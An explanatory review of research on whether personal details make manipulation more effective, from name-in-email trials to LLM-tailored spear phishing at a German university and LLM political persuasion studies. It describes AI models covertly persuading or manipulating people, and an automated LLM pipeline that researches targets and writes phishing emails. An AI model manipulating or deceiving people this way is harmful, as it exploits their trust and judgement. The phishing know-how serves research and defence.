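# How much personal detail increases manipulative success, and what that implies for AI persuasion risk

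## What counts as personal detail and how its effect is measured

Personalized manipulation is the use of facts about someone to steer their beliefs or actions by bypassing their judgement. Con artists and salespeople practised it long before computers. It is getting new attention because large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write and converse in text, can gather facts about a stranger and write a message tailored to them for a few cents. Much of the worry rests on the assumption that manipulation works better the more the manipulator knows about the target.

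The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent mock phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to make people click, reveal secrets or pay) to staff at a German university. Emails that LLMs wrote using each recipient's public information on the web got more than twice as many clicks as generic ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had LLMs argue politics with about 77,000 British adults. Giving the LLMs personal information about the listener raised agreement by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

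Both results can be right. The two teams used different facts for different purposes, and they measured different outcomes.

### Kinds of personal detail

A personal detail is any fact about a particular person that a message or conversation can draw on, from a name to a private worry. Personalization means using such details to choose who receives a message (targeting), to change what the message says (tailoring), or both. Political campaigns and advertisers call it microtargeting when they do both for small groups or individuals. A generic message goes to many people and uses no details about any of them.

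| Kind of detail | Example | How an outsider usually learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Name, email address | Directories, leaked records |
| Demographics | Age, sex, region | Forms, purchased data |
| Interests and work | Research field, job title, hobby | Staff pages, social media |
| Relationships | A manager, a sister, a supplier | Social media, organization charts |
| Personality | An anxious or outgoing temperament | Questionnaires, guesses from online behaviour |
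| Stated reasons | Why someone opposes a tax | Asking, or reading what the person wrote |
| Private vulnerabilities | Debt, grief, low self-worth | Confidences, guesses from behaviour |

An outsider can look up a job title and be nearly certain of it, but a personality profile is usually a guess. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), expects values and preferences to help a persuader more than demographics, which may be too broad. Teeny also points to chat histories as a new source of personal detail, since people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant.

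The two trials used details from different rows of the table. The political models received each person's opening opinion and written explanation of it, and in some versions nine demographic and political facts as well. The phishing emails used whatever a web search on an email address turned up, which at a university was mostly professional information. Neither trial used the kind of detail in the bottom row, but advertisers may have. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a law review article, cites journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Experimenters cannot ethically cause real harm to measure it, so there is probably the least evidence about the details that worry people most.

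### What a detail does in a message

Suppose a sender knows only that a woman is a marine biologist. Mentioning coral in the subject line can catch her attention in a full inbox. Knowing her field can also make the sender seem genuine, since strangers do not usually know it. The sender can use the fact to appeal to her motives, for example by offering money for fieldwork. Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, call this kind of matching "personalized persuasion", meaning that the content fits an individual's preferences, needs and motivations. The detail can also create a sense of closeness, since a chatbot that remembers her field and asks how the reef survey went may come to feel like an acquaintance. Or the sender may use the fact only to decide that she is worth writing to, without ever mentioning marine biology.

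*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an older scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that separates some of the same functions. The scheme distinguishes naming the recipient, framing a message in a familiar context, giving people feedback about themselves, and matching content to whatever drives the behaviour in question. It also includes openly claiming that a message was made specially for its reader, which requires no personal detail.

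These roles affect what an experiment can detect. If researchers send tailored and generic messages to similar people, they measure the effect of tailoring but miss any gain from targeting. A fraudster who uses personal data to find the recently bereaved might profit greatly while sending them all the same message. The roles can also conflict. A fact that signals closeness when a friend mentions it may be alarming from a stranger, and Teeny notes that personalization can backfire when people find it invasive.

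One possible explanation for the gap between the two trials is that apparent proof that a message is genuine has no close equivalent in an open political argument. A reader can weigh a claim about tax policy without knowing who wrote it, while the success of an email asking for a password depends almost entirely on who seems to have sent it.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups.

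The first family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. An influential version comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines online manipulation as the covert use of information technology to sway decisions by finding and exploiting a person's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. This definition fits secret profiling well, but it doesn't easily account for nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to the people subjected to them. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that leaves someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or misplaced guilt. This doesn't easily account for nagging either, so a third family describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion.

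Several philosophers have tried to get past the split. Robert Noggle holds that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Michael Klenk identifies manipulators by their carelessness, meaning that they use what works and do not care whether it shows the other person a real reason. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will succeed and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Cohen's list of typical features includes getting into the target's head and exploiting psychological weaknesses, and personal details help with both.

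The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. Honest (or "rational") persuasion has open aims and offers facts and reasons that the listener can scrutinize. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options, for example through a threat of violence. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation also includes guilt trips made up entirely of true statements.

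The word "deliberately" is harder to apply when the manipulator is an AI system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent as one of four contested elements of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm, and leaves open the possibility that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

One hard case for the definition is an argument that is true, relevant and tailored to the listener. Say a man tells a chatbot that he opposes a new bus lane because he drives his mother to hospital, and the chatbot answers with accurate figures showing that the lane would shorten patient-transport times. If the chatbot is open about its aim, this is honest persuasion, and good persuasion, because it gives him a reason he can check about a matter he raised. But the Stanford entry points out that a persuader might manipulate people merely by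 choosing which accurate information to present. If the chatbot withheld equally relevant figures against the bus lane, that would count against it under Klenk's account. It would also count against it under the hidden-influence account if the man had no easy way to learn that someone had given the chatbot a side to argue.

Experiments on opinion often don't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. In one of Akbulut and colleagues' conditions, the model had a covert goal but was also told not to deceive. The team calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may change their minds in response to fair argument, manipulative cues or both. It also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds. A large effect in such a trial is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and a small effect does not show that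 the model avoided it.

A marine biologist might receive an invitation to speak at a marine biology conference that does not exist. The invitation doesn't pressure her, and she knows the sender wants her to click. She reasons soundly that people who know her field are usually colleagues, but she is relying on a false story about who is writing and why, which security researchers call a pretext. The invitation is deceptive, so it counts as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition and under any account of manipulation as trickery. A generic fake password notice is deceptive in the same way. The true fact about her field adds no further lie and only makes the existing one easier to believe.

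### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers have counted at least five outcomes as success. Roughly from least to most consequential for the person, they are rating a message as persuasive, changing an opinion, clicking a link, disclosing something private, and paying. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) used the first, asking willing targets to rank personalized text messages by GPT-4 and by human authors from most to least convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions. Czybik and colleagues measured clicks, although a real attacker would want passwords or access to the network. Akbulut and colleagues measured several outcomes in one study. Their participants gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, chatted with the model for at least five exchanges and gave their opinion again. They then faced one task involving a commitment in principle and another involving money.

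Ratings are easier to collect than payments, but there are good reasons to doubt that they predict them. Someone who ranks messages for a study reads them carefully and knows they are tests, while an employee clearing an inbox between meetings reads less carefully and doesn't know which emails are tests. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) compared the effect of a security warning on suspect emails in role-play and in a realistic phishing test. In the realistic test, the click rate among people who opened the email was 37.2% with the warning and 48.9% without it, a weaker effect than in role-play.

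Each stage also filters who reaches the next, since only people who click see the fake login page. A message that attracts clicks through idle curiosity may bring many people who leave the page at once, while a duller message may bring fewer people who are more fully deceived. Payment also takes time, during which a bank or a relative can step in.

Measures of attitudes and decisions can give different results even within a single conversation. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people an expert-backed budget for flood defences in a fictional city, then had an AI assistant argue against the experts. When the assistant's tone was neutral, it shifted confidence in the experts less if it framed its points around the person's work or hobbies than if it did not. But there was no detectable difference in whether people approved or rejected the budget. In every condition, most people who had first approved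 the budget went on to reject it, which left less room for a difference to appear.

### Points, ratios and control groups

Suppose 1,000 people receive a generic email and 40 click, while another 1,000 receive a personalized email and 100 click. The click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link someone clicked, rises from 4% to 10%. The difference is 6 percentage points, or 60 extra clicks per thousand emails. The ratio is 2.5, so one could fairly report that personalization "more than doubled" clicks. The odds ratio is the odds of clicking in the personalized group (100 to 900) divided by the odds in the generic group (40 to 960), or 2.67.

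The odds ratio and the plain ratio are close at low rates, and readers often confuse them, but the gap between them grows as rates rise. If 40% of people had clicked on the generic email, the same odds ratio of 2.67 would correspond to 64% clicking on the personalized one, only 1.6 times as many. The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful of the three measures for estimating harm, because it converts directly into a number of victims.

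A click rate also depends on whether it is calculated from delivered or opened emails. The 2018 spoofing study counted clicks per opened email because people who never opened the message never saw the warning. If half of all recipients open an email, a 10% click rate on delivered messages becomes 20% on opened ones.

In opinion studies, a "point" is a unit on a scale of agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 is the average number of points people moved along that scale. It could mean that everyone moved by a fraction of a point, or that about one person in 23 moved by ten. It does not mean that 0.43% of people changed sides, so it can't be compared directly with a 6-point rise in clicks.

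The choice of control group can matter more than any of this arithmetic. In the political study, the strongest models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Personalization added only 0.43 points compared with the same kind of AI without the personal information. Quoting the larger number as the effect of personal detail would overstate it more than twentyfold. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar case from Lin and colleagues' experiments on voters. The chats all drew on participants' stated preferences, and an after-the-fact analysis suggested that personalization was the most effective strategy. A later experiment added a group that received unpersonalized answers, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the personalized group.

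The people in the control group also have to be comparable to those who get the personalized message. In the invented email example, everyone who got the personalized version might have had a public web page, while most of the others did not. If people with web pages click on generic emails 6% of the time, the gain from personalization shrinks from 6 points to 4. Something similar happened in the phishing trial, where the generic click rate was about 4% overall but about 6% among people with public information. Only the 6% figure allows a fair comparison, because it comes from the same kind of people who got the personalized emails.

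Finally, generic messages vary in effectiveness. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates were sent mock phishing emails in eight versions. A threat about course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions, even though it would apply to almost any student. A trial that compares a tailored invitation with a generic password notice therefore varies the theme as well as the level of personal detail.

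## Names, shared traits and compliance

The cleanest way to test the effect of a personal detail is to change only that detail. Names suit this well because a researcher can add or remove one without changing the request. Psychologists, charities, marketers and a court service have all run such tests. Adding a name usually helped, sometimes made no difference, and seems to have made one very large set of marketing emails less effective.

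### Remembered names and coincidences

Howard, Gengler and Jain (1995), in *What's in a Name?*, ran three experiments in which a requester did or did not remember a person's name, then asked that person to buy something. People agreed more readily when the requester had remembered. Forgetting a name did not lower compliance, so the difference did not come from people feeling slighted. The second and third experiments varied how likely it seemed that the requester would remember, and how much participants needed a boost to their self-image. The team concluded that people take being remembered as a compliment. Howard (1997), in *The Name Remembrance Effect*, uses a professor who remembers a student's name as the typical case, and describes the extra compliance as a way of repaying the compliment.

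That explanation doesn't carry over easily to automated messages. A professor who remembers one name among a hundred has made some effort for that student, but most people know that mail-merge software inserts names automatically.

Jerry Burger and colleagues (2004) led students to believe that they shared a birthday, a first name or a type of fingerprint with a stranger who then made a request. When the shared detail was a first name, donations more than doubled, according to Persuasion and Influence's *With name like that I bet you're generous* (2014). Compliance did not rise when the coincidence involved someone other than the requester, or when participants believed that the shared feature was common, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *What’s an easy way to get others to agree to help you* (2011).

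A workplace trial at the British tax authority is consistent with the point about rarity. In December 2012, about 1,500 staff in Southend received electronic greetings cards in which colleagues explained why they gave to charity through their pay. Behavioural Insights Team's *Charitable Giving* (2022) reports that adding the colleague's photograph raised sign-ups from 2.9% to 6.4%. It found no significant difference when the colleague was of the same gender or lived nearby, which are traits a person shares with thousands of others. But with so few sign-ups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

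Randy Garner, a behavioural scientist at Sam Houston State University, tested surveys from senders whose names were similar but not identical to the recipient's. In the Sun Journal's examples, Robert Greer might receive a survey from Bob Gregar, or Cynthia Johnston from Cindy Johanson. According to the abstract in Bakadesuyo's *Do we like people and things more when their names are similar* (2011), both undergraduates and professors returned the survey more often when the name on the cover letter resembled their own, regardless of how familiar the name was. Debatrix's *Hoe het horen van je naam jou beïnvloedt*, a Dutch article on persuasion, gives the return rate for a wholly different name as 30%.

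These experiments are mostly small and rely heavily on students. A reanalysis has also challenged earlier evidence that people disproportionately choose spouses, home towns and occupations that resemble their own names. A randomized test outside the laboratory is therefore more informative than another student sample.

Munz and colleagues (2018) emailed 30,297 potential donors about a real teacher's project on DonorsChoose, a website where the public pays for projects in American classrooms. Some recipients shared the teacher's surname. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that the surnames differed. A match raised the share who opened the email from 27.6% to 35.1% and the share who clicked from 4.6% to 6.9%. The average donation per recipient rose from 9 cents to 20 cents, although only one or two people in a thousand gave anything. The results held after the team controlled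 for shared ethnicity, which often accompanies a shared surname. In the published version, *Name Similarity Encourages Generosity*, Munz, Jung and Alter (2020) add that matching the full surname worked better than matching its first letter, its country of origin, or the donor's gender or ethnicity.

People with rare surnames were more likely to click than people with common ones such as Smith, but no more likely to open the email or donate. This doesn't fit well with Burger's finding, because the coincidence should have struck people with rare surnames more.

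### Adding a name to a real request

In early 2012, Laura Haynes, Donald Green and colleagues texted people in south-east England who had not paid court fines and were about to get a visit from a bailiff. The trial covered 5,450 debtors, according to J-PAL's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Alternative Text Messages*. Every text warned about the bailiff and gave a number to call. Some also included the debtor's name, some the amount owed, and some both.

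The first phase compared texts with silence. People who got no text paid £4.46 on average, and people in the text groups paid £10.94. The second phase dropped the silent group and compared the four texts among 3,633 people. IDP's *Do text messages help resolve the problem of late payment of fines?*, a summary from a Brazilian university, gives the average payments:

| Text | Average paid per person |
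|---|---|
| Standard | £8.34 |
| With the amount owed | £8.82 |
| With the name | £11.21 |
| With both | £9.68 |

The standard text and the text with the name differed only in the name, so the name accounts for the 34% gain. The averages include everyone assigned to a text, although only a little over half of the texts arrived. Among people who received one, the name raised the average payment by about £5.20. Most debtors paid nothing and a few paid a lot, so the averages can vary widely by chance, and it would be unwise to conclude that adding the amount weakened the effect of the name. But there is no sign here that including both details works better than including the name alone.

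The Behavioural Insights Team tested a larger request at Deutsche Bank in London, where the chief executive emailed staff to ask them to give a day's salary to charity. The team randomly assigned each employee to be greeted as "Dear colleague" or by name, as in "Dear David". About 5% of those greeted as "colleague" gave, compared with 12% of those greeted by name. In offices where volunteers also handed out sweets, the figures were 11% and 17%, so using the name raised giving by about 7 percentage points without sweets and 6 with them. The evidence on sweets is weaker because only some offices had them, and those offices may have differed in other ways. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) found that gifts had no added effect in its own workplace-giving trials.

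In other trials, the name was one of several changes, so we cannot tell how much of any effect came from it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Delinquent Debt Repayment* describes how the US Treasury rewrote its letter to debtors to address them by name instead of by debt number, simplify the addresses and shorten the link for paying online.

The largest randomized tests come from marketing. Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018), in *Personalization in Email Marketing*, worked with three organizations, the main one a company selling test preparation. Putting the recipient's name in the subject line raised the share who opened the email from 9.05% to 10.80%. Sales leads rose from 0.39% to 0.51% of recipients, and the share who unsubscribed fell from 1.2% to 1.0%. The team randomly chose which recipients saw their name, so differences between recipients cannot explain the gain. The company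 gained almost a third more leads, or about one extra lead for every 800 emails. That gain is worthwhile when a lead is worth $100 and adding a name costs nothing.

Marketers copied the trick widely, and it may have become less effective in some settings. Ariyh's *How to personalize email subject lines* summarizes two later experiments, conducted in German, with 3,521 university students and 3,700 local politicians. Putting the students' first names in the subject line brought no benefit. Their opening rate was about 3% lower in relative terms, a difference well within chance. The politicians were addressed by title and surname ("Mr. Smith"), and their opening rate rose by about 12% in relative terms. Their clicks rose by a similar proportion, but that could have been due to chance. The two groups differed in age, in how they were addressed and in what the email asked of them, so it is hard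 to know which of these explains the different results.

An earlier test on 82,000 addresses from a Planned Parenthood contact list in Missouri also found that a personalized subject line did little to raise opening rates. By contrast, NextAfter's *Impact of First Name personalization in the subject line* reports a 2021 test on about 65,000 recipients in which a first name raised the opening rate from 36.1% to 40.7%. NextAfter is a fundraising consultancy writing about its own work, so its result deserves less weight than an academic trial, but it suggests that using first names still worked in some cases.

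### Attention, liking and accountability

A name in a message might work by catching the reader's attention, making the sender more likeable, or making the reader feel personally responsible. All three predict more compliance, so simply comparing messages with and without a name can't distinguish between them, but some of the study designs can.

The evidence for attention is the strongest. In the test-preparation company's emails, offering a discount produced more leads only when the subject line contained the recipient's name, according to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*. If the name had merely given people a warm feeling, it should have helped with or without a discount. Howard and Kerin (2011), summarized in Bakadesuyo's *Are you influenced by names similar to yours?*, reached a similar conclusion from four experiments with student résumés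 and advertised brands. People spent longer on a résumé when the name on it resembled theirs and remembered more of it. They also distinguished more sharply between good and bad résumés, whereas liking alone would have made them rate both more highly.

That last result matters for manipulation. If a name mainly draws the reader's attention, it should help a plausible story and may hurt a flimsy one, because the reader examines both more closely.

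Burger's team had interpreted its own results in almost the opposite way, as a sign that people use a mental shortcut when they respond to requests. The two accounts may describe different situations, since someone facing a stranger with a request has to answer at once, while someone with a résumé has time to read it. Liking does seem to play some part. In the DonorsChoose trial, shared ethnicity predicted donations about as well as a shared surname did, but it did not predict who opened the email. That pattern makes sense if the surname first caught people's attention and a feeling of closeness then made some of them more generous.

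Accountability is the best guess for why the named email worked at the bank. The name appeared in the greeting of a message from the chief executive, where it could do little to make an employee notice the email, but it could turn a request to everyone into a request to David. Joinson and Reips (2005) describe an experiment by Barron and Yechiam that tested this more directly. An email asking for help got more replies, and longer and more helpful ones, when it was addressed to one person than when it was addressed to five. Psychologists have long known that people do less when others could act in their place. An employee might also suspect that the chief executive would notice who had given. But the University of Bristol reports that the named email worked at every rank, from managing directors down to analysts, whom the chief executive can hardly have known personally.

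In the fines trial, including the exact amount owed made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that the name worked by proving that the court had the debtor's file, since an exact sum proves that at least as well. Attention and accountability both remain possible explanations. A researcher could separate them by varying the name and the visible number of recipients in the same trial, but none of these field trials did.

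### When a detail puts people off

In *What's in a “Name”?*, Wattal, Telang and colleagues (2012) analysed more than 10 million emails from an online merchant to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the firm quietly matched products to their preferences, but badly when the email greeted them by name. The negative response was stronger among people who did not know the firm well, according to Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012). Wattal had already reported the same pattern in *Essays on Economics of Internet Personalization* (2005), which covered 600,000 emails to 35,000 customers.

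This finding does not necessarily contradict that of Sahni and colleagues, who tested a name in the subject line, whereas Wattal's team studied a personalized greeting. A name might attract attention in the inbox but irritate people as a greeting. Unlike Sahni's team, Wattal's team relied on a statistical model to adjust for differences between customers, which is less reliable than random assignment. The negative finding is probably real for that merchant, but it would be more convincing if a randomized trial had reproduced it.

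Psychologists use the word reactance for the resistance people feel when they think someone is pressing or watching them. White, Zahay and Thorbjørnsen (2008) applied the idea to email in *Getting too personal*. In two studies, people were less willing to click on highly personalized offers when the message mentioned things like their hobbies without explaining why the offer suited them.

The studies measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually clicked. *The legend of how because ruined a mailing*, a trade column in Chief Marketer, objected that the problem was clumsy writing rather than the use of data. It argued that the same message might have been well received from a travel agent the customer already used, and added that Amazon uses a great deal of knowledge about its customers without reciting it to them.

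Researchers who expect reactance do not always find it. De Keyzer, Dens and De Pelsmacker expected people to find personalized advertising on social networks more intrusive, but in a study of 202 people, those who perceived an ad as more personalized found it less intrusive and were more inclined to click. This result is harder to interpret because people may call an ad "personal" because they like it.

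The columnist's point about the travel agent has better support. Bleier and Eisenbeiss (2013) found that highly personalized banner ads raised clicks and purchases for retailers that customers trusted and lowered them for retailers they did not. Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, in *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, also report that clicks fell sharply when customers realized a firm had collected their information without asking.

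In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, Tucker (2014) studied ads that a US nonprofit supporting women's education in East Africa ran to 1.2 million Facebook users. Some ads had generic text, and others drew on what users had posted about themselves. While the study was under way, Facebook gave users more control over their personal information but did not change what advertisers could do with the data. The personalized ads had not done especially well before the change, but afterwards users were nearly twice as likely to click on them. Ads with generic text that reached the same kinds of people did no better than before.

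The privacy change reached everyone at once, so this part of the study is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized one. The generic ads make up for much of that weakness, because a general change in attitudes toward Facebook or the charity should have affected responses to them too. The gain was also largest for ads that used more unusual private facts, which should have caused the most discomfort. So people's reaction to a detail depended heavily on whether they felt in control of it, and that feeling changed even though advertisers used the data in the same way as before.

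All this gives an honest but unfamiliar firm a reason to use personal details sparingly, but it gives people only limited protection against fraud. A con artist can pose as a bank or a colleague, from whom people are more willing to accept personal details, and leave out any fact that would seem odd coming from that sender.

### How much one detail adds

The field trials with usable before-and-after rates give a fair idea of the range.

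| Trial and detail | Outcome | Without | With | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahni and colleagues, name in subject line | Opened | 9.05% | 10.80% | 1.75 points | 1.2 |
| Sahni and colleagues, name in subject line | Sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% | 0.12 points | 1.3 |
| NextAfter, name in subject line | Opened | 36.1% | 40.7% | 4.6 points | 1.1 |
| Munz and colleagues, shared surname | Opened | 27.6% | 35.1% | 7.5 points | 1.3 |
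| Munz and colleagues, shared surname | Clicked | 4.6% | 6.9% | 2.3 points | 1.5 |
| Behavioural Insights Team, name in greeting | Gave a day's pay | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 |
| Court fines, name in text | Average payment | £8.34 | £11.21 | £2.87 | 1.3 |

When a single detail works, it usually raises the number of responses by 10% to 50%. The increase at the bank was well above that, but there the head of the organization was asking its own employees. The effect was about zero for the German students and the Missouri mailing list, and the results from Wattal's merchant suggest it can be negative. Journals also publish successes more readily than failures, so the typical effect is probably nearer the low end. In absolute terms, the gains range from about one to about 75 extra responses per thousand messages, and much of that spread comes from differences in how many people would have responded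 anyway.

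## Personal details in phishing: what the experiments found

A personal detail makes a pretext more credible because it seems like something only a genuine sender would know. A marine biologist who gets an email about the reef survey she ran last spring will probably assume a colleague sent it.

Her reasoning is sound as long as fraudsters rarely mention such facts. If 60% of genuine emails from colleagues mention her work and only 2% of fraudulent ones do, seeing the detail should multiply the odds that an email is genuine by 30. If fraudsters get software that looks up her work for a few cents, and 60% of their emails mention it too, the multiplier drops to 1 and the detail is no longer evidence that an email is genuine. But she may go on trusting it for years, because she can't tell from the email that the odds have changed.

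Spear phishing, which is phishing that uses details about the recipient, takes advantage of that delay. In some experiments it has succeeded four or five times as often as the comparison messages. But in most of those experiments the messages differed in more than personal detail, and the gain tends to shrink when the comparison is fairer.

### Friends, strangers and employers

In April 2005, researchers sent several hundred Indiana University students emails that seemed to come from their friends. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team collected lists of friends from social networking sites and matched the names against the university's address book. The emails linked to a site that asked for the student's university password, although its web address plainly did not belong to the university. The team checked each password with the university's login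 service, without storing it, and counted an attack as successful only if the password worked, which is a much more serious outcome than a click. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address.

Of the 487 students who got a message from an apparent friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who got one from the stranger. Messages from the apparent friend succeeded 4.5 times as often, a difference of 56 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 13. The control group was small, so the true rate for strangers could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, but that is still far below 72%.

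Both groups received the same message, so its wording cannot explain the gap. Few later trials are as well controlled. The stranger's 16% success rate was already high, and the team suspected that the university email address and the university's name in the link had made the stranger more credible. A friend's name may make people curious about a link as well as more willing to trust it.

The students' reactions afterwards fit the idea that details work as proof. Many were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they saw no other way a message could come from a friend. Others assumed that the researchers had read their address books. They thought only an insider could know who their friends were, but that information was on public websites.

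The version published in 2007, *Social Phishing*, also reports an experiment that went wrong. The team meant to send students a message forwarded by a friend from a group of friends. Because of a coding error, each student instead got a message that greeted somebody else by name and appeared to come from the student's own account. Even so, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their passwords. The result is hard to interpret because such an email may provoke curiosity or alarm. But the obvious mistake in the social context clearly did not lower the success rate to that of an email from a stranger.

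A message can also succeed often without any fact about the individual. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. The sender needed to know only that the recipients were cadets. Schneier (2017), in *Spear Phishing Attacks*, reproduces the abstract of a field experiment by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, who sent more than 1,200 students a link to party pictures from an invented person. About 20% clicked when the link came by email and 42.5% when it came through Facebook. When asked why, 34% cited curiosity, the most common reason, and 16% said they thought they might know the sender.

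*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment by phone. The team made automated calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, testing ten versions of the call on 300 phones each. A recorded voice asked people to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only whether someone pressed any digit. The team counted those who did as "possibly tricked", unless they said afterwards that the call had not convinced them.

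Calls claiming to be from the US tax agency may have tricked 3 out of 600 people. Calls claiming to be from an invented payroll office at the university may have tricked 39 out of 600, 13 times as many. The only personal detail in the payroll calls was where the person worked.

That ratio overstates the effect of the detail, because the payroll calls came from a local number and the tax calls from a Washington one. In another version, the tax call also came from a local number and possibly tricked 6 out of 300 people. The payroll call with the same kind of threat, number and voice possibly tricked 21 out of 300, or 3.5 times as many. Some of that gap still comes from people's familiarity with tax scams, since several said they already knew that the tax agency does not make such calls.

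Tu and colleagues' test does not support their abstract's claim that the faked caller identity was the key factor. Showing the payroll office's name on the phone's screen raised the number of people possibly tricked from 21 to 31 out of 300, which could easily have been chance. There is much better evidence that claiming to call from inside the organization made a difference.

In an experiment by Aburrous and colleagues, female coworkers phoned 50 employees who knew them and persuaded 32% to give up their online banking usernames and passwords. Because the callers really were coworkers, the experiment measured what a dishonest insider could do, and an impostor might succeed less often.

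### A small trial with a large gap

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The control group got an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked. The second group got an email by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, the team's AI system researched each person on the web and wrote to them without human help, and 54% also clicked. For the fourth, a person could correct the AI system's work, and 56% clicked.

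The groups are so small that a single click changes the rate by about 4 percentage points. The true click rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 70% for the fully automated emails, and from about 4% to 30% for the control group. The gap is too wide to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The control email was also a poor match for the AI system's emails. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and edited it until email programs stopped blocking it, and the result mentioned a research seminar. The AI system's emails followed well-known principles of persuasion and offered people research collaborations in their own field. The jump from 12% to 54% therefore combines the effects of personal details, a better offer and better writing.

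The human experts' email is a more informative comparison. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, inviting students from any academic background to join interdisciplinary research projects. It used almost no personal detail, yet it did as well as emails that could mention a person's latest projects and collaborators. Among people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said personalization had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. So people noticed the details and believed they mattered, but there is no sign in the click rates that they did. With groups of 25, though, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, since an offer of research experience appeals more to students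 than to most other people.

The sign-up form had also told recruits that the researchers would use their background to send them targeted marketing emails, so a tailored message from a stranger would have surprised them less than it would most people. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, in which case the click rates among those who read it were higher.

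### The Braunschweig trial

The best evidence comes from a much larger experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig, which Czybik and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. It covered 7,741 staff, including researchers, administrators, technicians and student employees. The team built the experiment into the university's existing regular phishing training.

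The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of them and nothing for the other 3,731. People with no public information could not receive tailored emails, so the team randomly assigned half of them to get a generic email written by a human and half to get one written by an LLM. From the people with public information, the team randomly picked 100 to get emails tailored by a human researcher. It sorted the remaining 3,910 into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the LLM had produced. In each group, 200 randomly chosen people got one of the two generic emails. The remaining 3,310 people across the three groups got emails tailored by an LLM.

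Four LLMs produced the tailored emails automatically. The first extracted facts about the person from the top five search results, the second turned them into a profile, the third chose the most suitable sender from a list of invented people, and the fourth wrote the email. The team ran these small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on its own hardware for about three cents per email. They are far weaker than the models anyone can now use online. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles.

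A week before the first phishing emails went out, Czybik and colleagues told all staff that phishing training was coming, linked to material on how to spot fakes, and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The university's staff council and administration required this warning. In an earlier field experiment that the researchers cite, people clicked more when nobody had warned them, so the researchers reasonably treat their own click rates as a lower bound.

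The warning's effect on the comparison between tailored and generic emails is harder to predict. The human-written generic email was a fake password notice, closely modelled on ones from earlier training rounds, in which 5% to 7% of recipients had clicked. Staff who had just read about phishing may have been more alert to another password notice than to an invitation in their own field. If so, the warning made tailoring look more effective than it would have looked without one.

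The LLM's tailored emails got clicks from 10.0% of people, compared with 3.9% for generic ones, which the team describes as almost tripling the click rate.

### Comparing like with like

That comparison is not like for like, because about 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to people without public information, who clicked less often on the same emails:

| Email | People with public information | People without |
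|---|---|---|
| Tailored by LLM | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | – |
| Tailored by human | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | – |
| Generic, by LLM | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, by human | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

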